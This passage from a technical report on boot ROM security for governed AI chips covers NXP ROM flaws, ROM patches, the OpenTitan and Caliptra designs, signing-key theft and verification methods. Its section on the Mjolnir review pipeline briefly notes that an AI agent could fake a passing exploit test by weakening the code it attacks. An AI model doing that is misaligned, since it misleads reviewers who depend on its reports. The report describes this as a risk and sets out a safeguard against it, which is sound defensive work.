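*Another vulnerability in the LPC55S69 ROM* (Abbott, 2022) describes a second vulnerability in the same chip, which Abbott found in December 2021. It was in the ROM code that reads signed updates and was unrelated to the patch controller. An update begins with a 128-byte header made up of eight 16-byte blocks. The ROM copied this header into a fixed-size buffer, but it took the number of blocks from the header without checking it, so a number that was too large made the copy run past the end of the buffer. As on the Tegra X1, this happened before the signature check.

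An attacker could run code in the chip's recovery mode, which NXP calls ISP, even if the customer had restricted the chip to signed firmware. The code did not survive a reset, but while it ran, it could still read the chip's unique secret, from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker could copy the secret and calculate the keys on another computer, which is about the worst outcome for a governed chip.

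A ROM patch might fix this kind of mistake, and the LPC55S69 had a working patch controller. Yet NXP told Oxide that correcting it would take a new ROM revision and new versions of the chips. NXP's *MCU ROM SB2 loader Vulnerability* (2022) guarantees the fix only in LPC55S6x chips with a date code of 2222 (the 22nd week of 2022) or later. For older chips, it suggests workarounds such as turning off recovery mode.

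The likely reason is that NXP writes its patches at the factory. Its documentation describes the part of flash that holds them as an area nobody can reprogram. NXP's *Errata sheet LPC55S6x* (2021) also says that chips with a particular patch version and date code have a function that NXP added to the ROM. Customers with older chips apparently could not install it.

The patch route may have helped with chips NXP had not yet sold. For some versions of a related chip, the i.MX RT600, the bulletin lists date codes of chips that may or may not have the fix. The earliest is from September 2021, three months before Oxide discovered the flaw. Unless NXP already knew about the flaw, it probably wrote the fix into finished chips that were still in stock, which it could not have done by changing the masks.

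NXP had also said, in reply to the first report, that only approved laboratories could see its ROM code, which they reviewed for vulnerabilities. Abbott was surprised to find such a basic overflow in reviewed code. She had argued in 2021 that customers could have found the first flaw much earlier if NXP had published the code and documented the patch controller, and after the second flaw she again called for NXP to open its ROM code. Her own experience only partly supports this argument. She said on the podcast that she probably would not have spent so much time on the ROM if the source had been available, because reading it would have been less fun.

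### How many slots to build in

Makers use up the twelve or sixteen patch slots on ordinary problems. Nvidia used them for clocks and USB settings. Several of NXP's patches concerned power settings, which Abbott notes a maker may not settle until very late in development, well after the ROM is final. A designer can save slots by putting such values in a separate table that the ROM reads from fuses, so that changing one does not require a patch.

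The designer should then reserve some slots, and enough space for extra code, for use only after the chip goes on sale. The Tegra X1's patches averaged about 22 bytes of extra code each, and several needed none. A fix for a complicated flaw, such as the leftover pointer behind checkm8, could require changes in several places. Each entry also needs a spare fuse that turns it off, because otherwise a mistaken patch in fuses is as permanent as a mistake in the ROM.

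Space for patches is cheap compared with a chip revision. But the patch hardware can only replace what the processor reads from the ROM, so a patch can at best change how the ROM uses a faulty circuit, not alter the circuit itself. Apple could in principle have worked around the flaw in the A12's USB controller this way, by restoring the missing address reset or turning on the memory filter. Either change might have fitted into a short patch.

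### Who may write a patch, and until when

Nvidia and NXP allowed patches only at the factory. This is the safest rule against outsiders, and it lets the maker correct every chip that has not yet shipped, but not chips already sold.

Leaving the route open after sale would allow those chips to be patched, but Temkin's objection that attackers could then write their own permanent patches is serious. The owner of a governed chip could use an exploit once to burn in a patch that skips the signature check, then run the chip for years without repeating the attack.

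Locking the patch mechanism early enough can address much of this objection. The ROM would accept new patches only in the first moments after a reset, before it turns on USB or any other interface, and hardware would then block further writes until the next reset. Firmware could leave a patch in storage and restart the chip, but could not install the patch itself. An attacker who broke in through recovery mode, as in all three exploits on Nvidia's and Apple's chips, would gain control only after the lock had closed. The lock would not protect against flaws in the code that runs before it closes, so that code has to be very small.

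A phone user wants security fixes, but the owner of a governed chip may prefer to leave a known flaw unpatched. If the patch is an optional download, the owners of most concern will decline it. The chip's attestation should therefore include a hash of the patches in force, so that a remote party can refuse to deal with chips that lack the latest one. Attesting only the ROM's revision would not show which patches are in force. The Tegra X1 has a fuse that records the version of its ROM patches, but a version number only identifies the patches the chip should have.

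### Whether a patch needs a signature

The Tegra X1's patches have error-correcting codes, which guard against misread fuses, but no signature. On a chip that accepts patches only at the factory, this is defensible as long as the maker trusts everyone on the production line. If the chip still accepts patches after sale, they need a signature. Otherwise any program that reaches the patch controller can rewrite the root of trust, as on the LPC55S69.

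Storing the signature can be expensive. The Tegra X1 checks firmware with a 2,048-bit RSA key, and a signature made with such a key is also 2,048 bits long:

2,048 ÷ 32 = 64 words, out of the 80 words available for patches

An elliptic-curve signature can be a quarter of that size. Alternatively, the ROM can check the signature once, burn only the patch into the fuses and rely on the fuses from then on.

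Another option is to keep signed patches in ordinary flash and check them at every start. Flash has plenty of room, and the maker can correct a bad patch. But an owner could delete the patch or restore an older one that still has a valid signature, much as hackers kept loading the flawed firmware of Nvidia's TSEC. To prevent this, the chip needs a fuse counter that records the oldest set of patches it may accept, and it must refuse to start without an acceptable set. Nintendo's counter for system versions prevents rollback in the same way, one boot stage later.

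With any of these designs, someone who stole the signing key, or the maker under a court order, could change the first code the chip runs. Mask ROM alone does not carry this risk. A separate key for ROM patches would limit the risk if the maker kept it offline and used it perhaps a few times in the life of a chip.

### When the patches take effect

A patch can correct only code that runs after the ROM has loaded the patch. The fix for the Switch worked because the patches were in place before recovery mode answered its first USB request. If the ROM had started USB first, an attacker could have used the flaw before the patches loaded. The ROM should therefore load its patches before it reads anything an outsider can influence, including the contents of external flash.

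A patch cannot fix code that runs before it is applied. That code includes at least the patch loader and, in designs with signed patches, the signature check and the code that reads the patch file. The file-reading code is especially suspect because Abbott's second flaw was in code of this kind. A fixed format, with a fixed length and no fields that specify how much the ROM should copy, would prevent that mistake.

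An owner with laboratory equipment could also try to stop the patches from loading. If fault injection makes the ROM skip the patch loader, the old flaw comes back, and a published exploit for unpatched chips will work again. The hardware should keep USB and every other external interface off until the patch controller signals that it holds all the patches and has locked.

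## Dividing boot code between a frozen and an updatable part

ROM patches can correct only a few instructions, and the maker has to reserve space for them before knowing what will go wrong. The main alternative is to put as little code as possible in the ROM. The ROM code checks and starts a second stage, stored in rewritable memory, that carries out most of the boot process. If someone finds a flaw in it, the maker can replace the second stage with a new signed version.

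Two published designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, work this way. OpenTitan, which began as an open version of Google's Titan, is a complete security chip. Caliptra is a block of about a quarter of a square millimetre that chip makers build into a larger data-centre processor. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a study of bugs in such designs, reports that OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks and that Caliptra provides the root of trust for data-centre chips.

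### What has to stay in the ROM

The ROM has to contain everything that determines which second stage may run. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that maintains Caliptra, specifies its ROM's checks in detail. Simplified, they are:

1. Compare the hash of the maker's list of public keys with the hash in the fuses.
2. Find the key that the firmware uses in that list, and reject it if a fuse marks it as revoked.
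3. Verify the signatures on the firmware's header.
4. Use the hashes that the header vouches for to check the rest of the firmware.
5. Compare the firmware's version number with the lowest one the fuses allow.

If any of these checks were in the second stage, an attacker could replace the check along with the code it examines. The version check prevents the kind of rollback that defeated Nvidia's TSEC.

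The ROM also has to put the chip's secrets out of reach before it starts code that somebody might have replaced. Both designs follow a standard called DICE, in which each stage receives a secret calculated from the one before:

secret for the next stage = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next stage ‖ security settings)

HMAC is a hash function that also takes a key, so nobody can calculate the result without the current secret. The next stage gets only the result, and the chip derives that stage's attestation key from it. Changing a single byte of the firmware changes the derived key.

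The Tegra X1's ROM locked the secrets as its last task, so the USB exploit ran before they were locked. Caliptra's hardware decrypts the chip's secret at power-on and clears it immediately after deriving the first key. From then on, even the ROM can use keys only through the hardware and cannot read them.

### What can leave the ROM

USB code is the best candidate for removal from the frozen part, since attackers used it to break the Tegra X1 and both sets of Apple chips. If Nvidia and Apple had put USB recovery in an updatable stage, they could have repaired all three flaws on devices already sold, including the hardware error behind usbliter8, which a new USB driver could have worked around. Network code, file systems and most other drivers can move to the updatable part for the same reason.

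Some file parsing has to stay in the ROM, because the ROM must find the signature in a firmware file before checking it. Caliptra keeps this simple by giving every field in the first part of the file a fixed size. One kind of public key takes 48 bytes, and the format leaves the other 2,544 bytes of the field unused instead of recording a length. The sizes of the programs are in a table that the ROM verifies before it checks the programs. NXP's ROM used a size from the file before verifying it, which caused the second flaw that Abbott found.

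Recovery code is harder to move out of the ROM, because a chip with blank or damaged flash has no second stage to run. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes a chip with room for two copies of its second stage, called ROM_EXT. The ROM tries the newer copy first and falls back to the other if the signature is invalid. ROM_EXT also provides a rescue mode, which the maker can update. For a chip with no valid copy, OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification* keeps a basic loading mode in the ROM. This mode starts only if someone has set certain pins, and a maker could use it in the factory and then disable it with a fuse.

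In Caliptra, another part of the chip or server writes the firmware into a 256-kilobyte buffer called the mailbox, and the hardware discards anything that arrives before the ROM is ready. In a newer arrangement, the firmware comes over a dedicated link from the server's management controller. Because other components deliver the firmware, the ROM needs no USB stack or flash driver.

If a maker turns off the ROM's loading mode, a chip with two damaged copies of the second stage can never boot again. This would be hard to accept in a phone but is more tolerable in a governed chip, because an owner who deliberately damages both copies gains nothing. Accidental damage would still be expensive, so the maker should ensure that no single update overwrites both copies.

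### How OpenTitan and Caliptra divide the work

| | OpenTitan (Earl Grey chip) | Caliptra 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In the ROM | memory protection, choice of copy, key and signature checks, first secret, basic loading mode | key, signature and version checks, first secrets and certificates, debug unlocking, some factory steps |
| Updatable | ROM_EXT, then the owner's firmware | "first mutable code", then the runtime firmware |
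| Who signs the first updatable stage | the maker | the maker and the owner |
| Slots for the maker's keys | 4 elliptic-curve, 4 post-quantum | 4 elliptic-curve, and 4 or 32 post-quantum |

When an OpenTitan chip starts, its hardware allows the processor to execute only the ROM. The ROM checks the second stage's signature before making that stage executable. This restriction would have hindered the attack on the Tegra X1, which had no memory protection.

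According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, Caliptra's ROM also writes the chip's secret into fuses at the factory and handles requests to unlock debugging. During an unlock request on a finished chip, the ROM waits in a loop for commands, each with a length field that the ROM has to validate. Putting this code in the ROM lets engineers examine a chip whose firmware does not start, but a mistake in it would be permanent and might open the debugging port. Asking a supplier for a list of every input that a finished chip's ROM accepts is therefore better than asking for a "minimal" ROM, which is too vague.

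Most of Caliptra's features are in its runtime firmware, which handles more than 100 mailbox commands. MacDonald and colleagues describe a bug in which the runtime accepted some commands without checking the caller's privileges or the memory address the caller supplied. This could let unprivileged software read or write arbitrary memory by DMA. The study's AI agents also found 37 new security bugs in the runtime, all confirmed by Caliptra's maintainers. The count is weak evidence of how the runtime compares with the ROM, because the researchers scanned the runtime more often. A maker can repair all of these runtime bugs on chips in use.

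A chip with Caliptra also contains frozen code outside Caliptra. In the newer arrangement, a second controller starts alongside Caliptra from a ROM that each chip maker adapts. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, this ROM copies fuse values into Caliptra, including the list of revoked keys and the lowest permitted firmware version. An attacker who took over this ROM could presumably copy a blank list instead, and Caliptra would then accept a revoked key. Apple's Secure Enclave similarly depended on the main processor, and blackbird exploited that dependence.

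CHIPS Alliance requires hardware to copy the chip's secret and the hash of the maker's keys without involving the second controller's ROM, but only if the maker wants Caliptra certified under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. The rule does not cover revoked keys or version numbers. For a governed chip, hardware should copy those too.

### Which AI chips use these designs

According to CHIPS Alliance, Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in the cloud chips they design themselves, and AMD has committed to using it in server chips. Nvidia has contributed to the specification, whose intended scope includes data-centre GPUs. In *Caliptra*, SemiAnalysis expected all four companies to use the design.

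None of these statements names an AI accelerator. When AMD (2026) launched its MI400 accelerators in July, it listed secure boot among their features but did not mention Caliptra or OpenTitan. Jon Peddie Research reports a silicon root of trust in one of them, the MI455X, but does not identify the design. Some accelerators probably do contain Caliptra, but a buyer should ask the maker to confirm this and give the ROM version. A certificate would be better evidence, but in early 2026 CHIPS Alliance was still "exploring" a conformance programme, according to its *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026*.

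Chip makers are supposed to adopt Caliptra's code without changing it, so they all benefit when one of them finds a bug before manufacture. After manufacture, a flaw in the shared ROM could affect accelerators and processors from several companies, and a regulator could not rely on a competitor's chips instead.

### What an update cannot repair

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the ROM before it checks a signature can load any second stage, including one from before the latest update. The maker's repairs to later stages then make no difference. Making the ROM smaller lowers the chance of such a flaw but does not limit its consequences.

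If the flaw is in an optional part of the ROM, such as a loading mode, updated firmware can burn a fuse that turns this part off. For this to work, the designer must have provided a fuse for each optional function, and the update must reach the chip before an attacker does.

Even a brief takeover of the ROM could have lasting effects on attestation. Caliptra's ROM signs a certificate that identifies the firmware the chip has loaded and the key that firmware will use. An attacker in control of the ROM could not read the signing key, but could probably have the hardware sign a certificate that lists genuine firmware alongside the attacker's own key. The attacker could then produce false attestations on another computer, long after the chip had restarted. To prevent this, the hardware itself would have to measure the firmware and fill in the certificate, which would move more complexity into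 circuits that nobody can update either.

### When someone steals a signing key

Whoever has the maker's signing key can replace the updatable part with anything they like. The more code a designer moves out of the ROM, the more the key's holder controls. The key could be stolen, or its legitimate holder could come under political pressure.

Signing keys do leak. In 2023 a ransomware group published files it had stolen from the PC maker MSI. The security company Binarly found that the files included private Intel Boot Guard keys for more than a hundred products. Because Boot Guard's public key is in fuses, the affected machines will keep accepting firmware signed by anyone who downloaded the private keys.

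In 2024 Binarly reported a different failure, which it named PKfail. Hundreds of PC models had shipped with a test key that the firmware supplier AMI had labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and somebody had posted the private half in a public code repository. Anyone with the private key could bypass UEFI Secure Boot, a later check that PCs apply to the operating system's bootloader. This key was in rewritable memory, so PC makers could replace it with a firmware update. The two leaks show the trade-off of storing a key in fuses, which prevents attackers from replacing it but also prevents the maker from replacing it after a leak.

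OpenTitan guards against the second kind of mistake by giving every key a type. The ROM of a finished chip accepts only production keys, so a test key left in by accident would not work.

If the ROM is sound, DICE limits what a thief can do with a stolen signing key. The chip will run the thief's firmware, but it will derive different attestation keys and record the firmware's true hash in the certificate. A remote party that accepts only known releases can therefore reject the chip. This does not protect a usage limit that the firmware enforces by itself, because the thief's version can leave the limit out.

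Google uses the same property to recover from firmware bugs in Titan. *Securing the Boot Process* explains that Google can issue new certificates that only chips with the repaired firmware can use.

### Spare keys and revocation

A maker can prepare for theft by giving each chip several public keys and a way to revoke them. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, in an older version, put the public keys in the ROM itself. The project has since moved them to one-time programmable memory, so that the factory can give new chips a different set without changing the masks. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* sets out the space they take up, for a version of the design whose post-quantum keys were small:

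(4 × 68 bytes) + (4 × 40 bytes) + a 32-byte hash of all the keys = 464 bytes

The first slot is for a key used in testing and repair, which leaves three for normal use. Each slot can change from blank to provisioned and from provisioned to revoked, but never back.

Caliptra needs less space because it stores one 384-bit hash of the whole list of keys. Each key has a fuse that marks it as revoked. A chip can therefore have dozens of spare keys, but nobody can add a new one later.

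How much revocation helps chips already in use depends on whether the maker or the thief reaches them first. OpenTitan warns that its spare keys do not protect devices produced before the maker learns of a theft, though its design leaves each key's status writable so that the maker can revoke keys in the field. An update can burn the revocation into a chip, but a thief who gets there first can load a second stage that never does so. On a governed chip, the owner may be working with the thief and can decline the update.

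A remote verifier needs to know which key a chip has used. Caliptra includes the key's number in its measurements, so the verifier can reject any chip that started with a stolen key, even if the chip has not revoked that key.

If malicious software could burn the revocation fuses, it might revoke every key and leave the chip unable to start. OpenTitan requires ROM_EXT to block access to the fuses before starting the owner's code.

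### Requiring several signatures

A stolen key is less useful if the ROM requires a second signature from another party. Caliptra can require one signature from the chip maker and one from the owner, so that neither can install firmware alone. In a governed chip, the second key could belong to a regulator or an independent laboratory. The factory would have to burn the hash of this second key into fuses before sale, because if those fuses are blank, Caliptra accepts any second key that comes with the firmware and only records it.

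Requiring more signatures makes theft less dangerous but makes it easier to lose the ability to sign at all. Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss during the life of the chip, and that these events are independent:

| Signatures required | A thief can sign | The legitimate holders can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| the only key | 5% | 5% |
| both of two keys | 0.25% | 9.75% |
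| any two of three keys | 0.73% | 0.73% |

For the last row, the calculation is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. The percentages are illustrative, and real keys are less independent than the calculation assumes. If all three holders use the same model of signing device, one flaw in it could expose every key. Still, requiring two of three keys seems a sensible default for a chip that has to receive updates for a decade.

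The ROM can verify each key holder's signature separately, which lets anyone see who approved a release. With threshold signing, the holders instead split a single key into shares and produce one ordinary signature together. The ROM then needs no extra code, and for many schemes the holders can redistribute the shares without changing the chips. But outsiders can't tell from the signature which holders took part, and anyone who kept a copy of the whole key from before the split can sign alone. For the first updatable stage of a governed chip, separate signatures are probably worth the extra code.

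### Publishing every release

A public log makes misuse of a key easier to detect. *Securing the Boot Process* describes a proposal by the VPN company Mullvad in which the owner of a server signs every firmware and operating system image that the server can boot, and adds it to a log where no one can change old entries. Outsiders can watch the log for entries that should not be there. The proposal also calls for reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code, get exactly the same file, and confirm that the release contains nothing else.

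A chip can still run a release that is missing from the log, since the ROM checks only the signature. A thief has no reason to publish malicious firmware. The log becomes useful when a remote party searches it for the firmware hash in the chip's attestation and rejects the firmware if the hash is missing.

This would also expose a secret release meant for a single chip. OpenTitan lets a signer restrict firmware to particular devices by including their identities in the signed data. This helps with debugging, because an engineer can sign firmware that works on only one test chip. Someone could also use the feature to lift a limit for one favoured customer, so the log should cover restricted releases too.

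### Signature algorithms fixed in the ROM

The ROM's signature check depends on a mathematical problem that attackers cannot solve in practice. Many existing chips use RSA or elliptic curves. With either, a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, allowing its operator to sign a second stage for any chip that uses that key.

The maker could not prevent this with an update. New firmware can check later stages with a post-quantum algorithm, one designed to resist quantum computers, but the ROM will still accept a second stage with a forged old-style signature. A ROM patch of a few hundred bytes is far too small to hold a new signature algorithm.

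The two open designs show how quickly the choice of algorithm can change:

| Design | Signatures that the ROM checks |
|---|---|
| OpenTitan, early draft | RSA |
| OpenTitan, first hybrid version | elliptic curve and SLH-DSA |
| OpenTitan, current version | elliptic curve and ML-DSA-87 |
| Caliptra 1 | elliptic curve, with LMS as an option |
| Caliptra 2 | elliptic curve and either LMS or ML-DSA-87 |

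SLH-DSA, ML-DSA and LMS are post-quantum algorithms. The early OpenTitan draft is still in the code of Open Se Cura, a related project, and the draft's firmware header has a field for a "public key modulus", a term from RSA. Once a chip is made with any of these ROMs, the algorithms in its ROM can't be changed.

The US National Security Agency's CNSA 2.0, first published in 2022, lists the algorithms approved for national security systems. Under its timetable, firmware should preferably be signed with the new algorithms by 2025 and only with them by 2030. New equipment for these systems generally has to comply from January 2027. The list includes LMS and ML-DSA-87 for firmware but not SLH-DSA, which may be why OpenTitan changed algorithms. Commercial AI chips do not have to follow these rules unless a buyer needs them for such a system. But a chip whose masks are finalised in 2027 could easily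 still be running after 2030, so a ROM limited to RSA or elliptic curves would be a poor choice for any governed chip.

The new algorithms have much larger keys and signatures. In Caliptra's format, an elliptic-curve public key and signature are 96 bytes each, while an ML-DSA-87 public key is 2,592 bytes and a signature is 4,627. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* recommends that chips with several such keys store only their hashes.

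LMS has a key of just 48 bytes and a signature of 1,620, but each LMS key can sign only a limited number of times. Caliptra's settings allow:

2¹⁵ signatures per key × 32 keys = 1,048,576 signatures

This is plenty for firmware. But each signature uses up a one-time secret, and if the maker uses the same secret for two different releases, an attacker may be able to forge a signature for a third. Restoring a signing machine from an old backup could cause such reuse. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the keys on several secure devices in different places, which also avoids copying one key between sites.

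Both current designs require an elliptic-curve signature as well as a post-quantum one. The post-quantum algorithms are newer, and someone might still find a weakness in them or in the code that verifies their signatures. An attacker would still have to defeat the elliptic-curve signature. OpenTitan has a fuse setting that turns off the ML-DSA check. This could keep chips usable if the check rejected valid firmware, but it would remove the protection against quantum computers, so the factory should lock the setting on a governed chip.

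### Adding a second root of trust to the chip

A designer can also put two independent roots of trust on one chip, as Apple did with the Secure Enclave. A second root as small as Caliptra adds little area. The bigger drawback is that it brings another frozen ROM, which could have its own unfixable flaw.

Whether two roots make the chip safer depends on how it uses them. If a job must pass checks by both roots before it runs, an attacker has to break both. If each root guards something different, breaking either one lets an attacker do some damage. Caliptra and the chip maker's own security controller divide the work this way, with each responsible for different functions. Where both checks are required, the two roots should also have different ROM code, written by different people, because otherwise one flaw could open both. The Tegra X1 showed that they need separate power and clocks as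 well.

### A root of trust on a replaceable module

The last option is to put the root of trust on a part that a technician can replace. Pay-television companies did this with smart cards. When pirates broke one generation of cards, the company sent subscribers new cards that worked in their existing receivers. Many servers already have a separate security chip. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has a standard called DC-SCM for putting this chip and the server's management controller on a removable card. Replacing a card costs far less than replacing the AI chips it protects.

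The owner, however, has access to the wires between the module and the AI chip. CHIPS Alliance warns that a physical attacker with reasonable skill can defeat a separate root of trust by inserting a small circuit on its connection to flash. The root of trust then checks genuine firmware while the processor receives something else. This is one reason Caliptra is inside the processor.

To resist such an attack, the AI chip would have to verify the module's identity, encrypt the connection and run only when the module is present. This would require the chip to have its own key and frozen code, and a flaw in that code would be as permanent as one in any boot ROM. The code could be small if the module handled recovery, updates and policy. The chip would also need a fuse counter so that it could reject older generations of modules. Otherwise, the owner could keep an old module whose security had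 been broken and reinstall it after the inspector left.

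## Finding flaws before the ROM is frozen

Even when a designer moves most of the boot code into updatable stages, some stays in the ROM, and the maker has to find the mistakes in that code before the factory produces the masks. The table lists eight kinds of check in the order a team would normally use them, and rates each against the Tegra X1's overlong copy, the outdated pointer behind checkm8 and the USB controller error behind usbliter8. The ratings are judgements based on how each flaw works, not results of tests that Nvidia or Apple ran.

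| Check | Tegra X1 | checkm8 | usbliter8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take USB out of the ROM | yes | yes | yes |
| Use a memory-safe language | yes | probably | no |
| Review the ROM code | yes | possibly | no |
| Fuzz the code on a computer | yes | with a memory checker | no |
| Prove memory safety | yes | if the proof covers two sessions | if the hardware model is pessimistic |
| Test on programmable hardware | yes | with a memory checker | with malformed packets |
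| Attack early samples | yes | possibly | possibly |
| Open the code to outsiders | yes | possibly | unlikely |

### Leaving code out and choosing a language

Removing a feature is the easiest check and the only one that would certainly have kept all three flaws out of the ROM. A maker that needs USB recovery in the ROM can still simplify that feature. For example, if Apple's ROM had reset the whole chip after every cancelled DFU session, it would have started the next session with an empty pointer, and checkm8 would not have worked.

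Programmers almost always write boot code in C, according to *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers* (Cook, Khazem and colleagues, 2020). C gives direct access to hardware and produces compact programs, but it lets a program copy any number of bytes from any address. Caliptra's developers wrote its ROM in Rust, which normally checks each copy against the size of the data. On the Tegra X1, such a check would have stopped the program when a computer requested 65,535 bytes of a two-byte status.

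Rust's compiler also rejects most code that uses a buffer after freeing it. Programmers can switch off this protection in sections marked "unsafe", and drivers that share memory with hardware usually need a few such sections. The checkm8 flaw would therefore have been less likely in Rust, but still possible. Rust could not have prevented usbliter8, because the USB controller wrote to memory without going through the program.

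A memory-safe language still allows many other mistakes. MacDonald and colleagues collected 34 security bugs that developers fixed in Caliptra's core firmware between April and October 2026. Fifteen involved missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature verification, or data that could change after it was checked but before it was used.

### Reviewing the USB code

A careful reader could have found the Tegra flaw, because the whole mistake was in a few lines of one routine. fredericb.info's *amlogic-usbdl* (2021) describes a bug in a boot ROM from the chip maker Amlogic that an attacker could use to run unsigned code. The researcher found it by studying the ROM's USB code, having already found a similar, critical bug the same way in the boot ROM of Samsung's Exynos chips.

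The author had to reconstruct both programs from machine code. A chipmaker has the source code, so it can do the same review in much less time. Reviewers should follow every length and address that the connected computer supplies through the code to the line that checks it.

This would not have exposed checkm8, which was caused by a missing line in the code that cancels a session. To find that kind of bug, reviewers have to check what every persistent variable holds after each exit from a routine, including exits that ordinary use never triggers.

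### Reviewing with AI agents

Mjolnir, which MacDonald and colleagues published in November 2026, uses AI agents to review firmware and hardware designs for roots of trust. The maintainers of a project first write a threat model of at most 90 lines, which lists what the chip must protect and from whom. The agents then work in stages:

1. One agent surveys the project and summarises its boot stages, its trust boundaries and any deliberate oddities that look like bugs.
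2. A separate agent examines each source file and reports possible flaws.
3. Another agent merges reports that have the same cause.
4. A reviewing agent tries to reject each report. It may rate a flaw as exploitable only if it can build a step-by-step argument from the actual code.
5. For each surviving report, an agent writes a test that triggers the flaw and runs it with the project's own tools.

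An agent could fake a successful test by weakening the code it is supposed to attack. An ordinary program therefore checks that the agent changed only test files, and the reviewing agent looks at the test again.

The researchers ran Mjolnir on six targets totalling 72,200 lines of code. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheap Google model. The final labels, "confirmed" and "rejected", rest on the judgement of the projects' maintainers.

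| Target | Lines | Confirmed | Rejected | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware (three scans) | 12,500 | 24 | 0 | $180 |
| ROM and protocols of Caliptra's second controller | 12,800 | 9 | 1 | $114 |
| Caliptra's identity service for other components | 14,300 | 0 | 0 | $39 |
| OpenTitan's ROM_EXT | 1,300 | 3 | 0 | $47 |
| OpenTitan's top-level hardware design | 23,500 | 5 | 0 | $146 |
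| OpenPRoT, firmware for server security chips | 7,800 | 10 | 1 | $60 |

Scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware with two other models added 13 confirmed findings, for a total of 64. Some are repeats, because a bug found in three scans counts three times. The 24 findings in the first row represent about 16 different bugs, and the other two models may have found some of the same ones, so the total number of different bugs is probably between 43 and 56.

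Few of the findings were false alarms. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 51 of 53 were correct, as were 10 of 12 sampled findings with Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model. When the researchers gave Flash a general request to look for vulnerabilities, without the rest of Mjolnir, between a fifth and a third of the labelled findings were wrong.

However, the maintainers often disagreed about what counts as a security bug. They agreed on about half of the 56 Caliptra findings that more than one of them judged, which is no better than chance. One maintainer tended to reject a finding about a missing safeguard if the flaw was not exploitable by itself. The researchers settled 26 disputes themselves and upheld the finding in 20. The researchers' broader definition is the right one for a boot ROM, because checkm8 combined two bugs that each looked minor.

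Mjolnir misses many bugs. Of the 34 known Caliptra bugs, it found 10 with Flash and 17 with Argon. The Flash agents had spotted 18, but the review stages wrongly dismissed eight of them. Results also varied between scans. When Flash scanned the same code five times, 16 of the 25 issues appeared in only one scan. One clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a ROM is sound. A scan of all six targets costs about $590, far less than a chip revision, so a maker can afford to repeat it many times with several models and have a person read the rejected reports.

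Mjolnir would very probably have caught the Tegra overflow. It might have flagged checkm8's outdated pointer but then classified it as harmless. Its agents assume that hardware outside the scanned code behaves as specified, so a scan of Apple's ROM would have missed usbliter8. A scan of the USB controller's design might have found it, because that design contained the incorrect subtraction.

Three root-of-trust projects now run Mjolnir on proposed code changes, and it scanned more than 800 changes in four months. This works well for a ROM under development, because even a small deletion, such as the address reset that Apple dropped after the A11, gets its own review.

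### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, a program sends huge numbers of malformed inputs to the code under test and watches for failures. Boot code is awkward to fuzz on a real chip. Cook and colleagues explain that engineers can observe it only through debug ports, that extra monitoring code may not fit in the ROM, and that there is no file system for recording results. Teams can avoid these problems by compiling the boot code for an ordinary computer and connecting it to a simulated USB controller.

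Fuzzing the Tegra code with random length fields would have crashed it almost at once. To trigger the checkm8 flaw, the fuzzer would have had to abandon a transfer halfway and start a new session, and even then most chips would not have crashed. The team would also have needed a memory checker, which reports any use of freed memory, even if it causes no visible harm. These tools usually delay reusing freed memory, so the new buffer would have received a different address and the checker would have detected the use of the old pointer.

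Such a setup would have missed usbliter8 if the simulated controller followed the manual. Whoever writes the simulation is likely to share the misunderstanding that caused the flaw.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

Fuzzing tests only a sample of inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. Cook and colleagues proved that the first code to run in Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres is memory safe, meaning it never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. They used a model checker called CBMC, which turns a C program into a logical formula. The formula is true only if some input makes the program break a rule, such as by reading past the end of an array. A solver then either finds such an input or shows that none exists.

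Loops are difficult because the formula has to spell out every repetition. Boot code mostly loops over arrays of known size, so the researchers could set a limit for each loop and have CBMC prove that the loop never exceeds it. AWS automatically reruns the proof whenever a developer changes the code.

The proof also needs a model of the hardware. A program controls a device by reading and writing certain memory addresses, but those addresses don't behave like ordinary memory. For example, each read may return a different value. The most cautious approach is to assume that a read can return any value. This can produce false alarms, so engineers often write a more exact model of the device.

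CBMC would have found the Tegra overflow, because the ROM read past a two-byte value. It could have found checkm8's flaw if the proof had covered a cancelled session followed by another one. For usbliter8, the result would have depended on the hardware model. If the engineers had assumed that the USB controller writes only inside its buffer, the proof would have succeeded even though the chip was vulnerable. A model that let the controller write wherever the memory filter allows would have made the proof fail until somebody turned the filter on. Engineers should use this more pessimistic kind of model for any device that can write to memory.

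AI has greatly reduced the work such proofs take. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years, even though its programmers had written the code with a proof in mind. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs in them that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software, so fuzzing had missed those bugs. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

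The proofs apply to compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover only 239 entry points in the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program will end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but it may still give the wrong answer.

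A week later, the security firm Zellic announced a similar proof for the more complicated x86 processors used in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026) says in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the proof covers everything a Linux process does while running one complete program.

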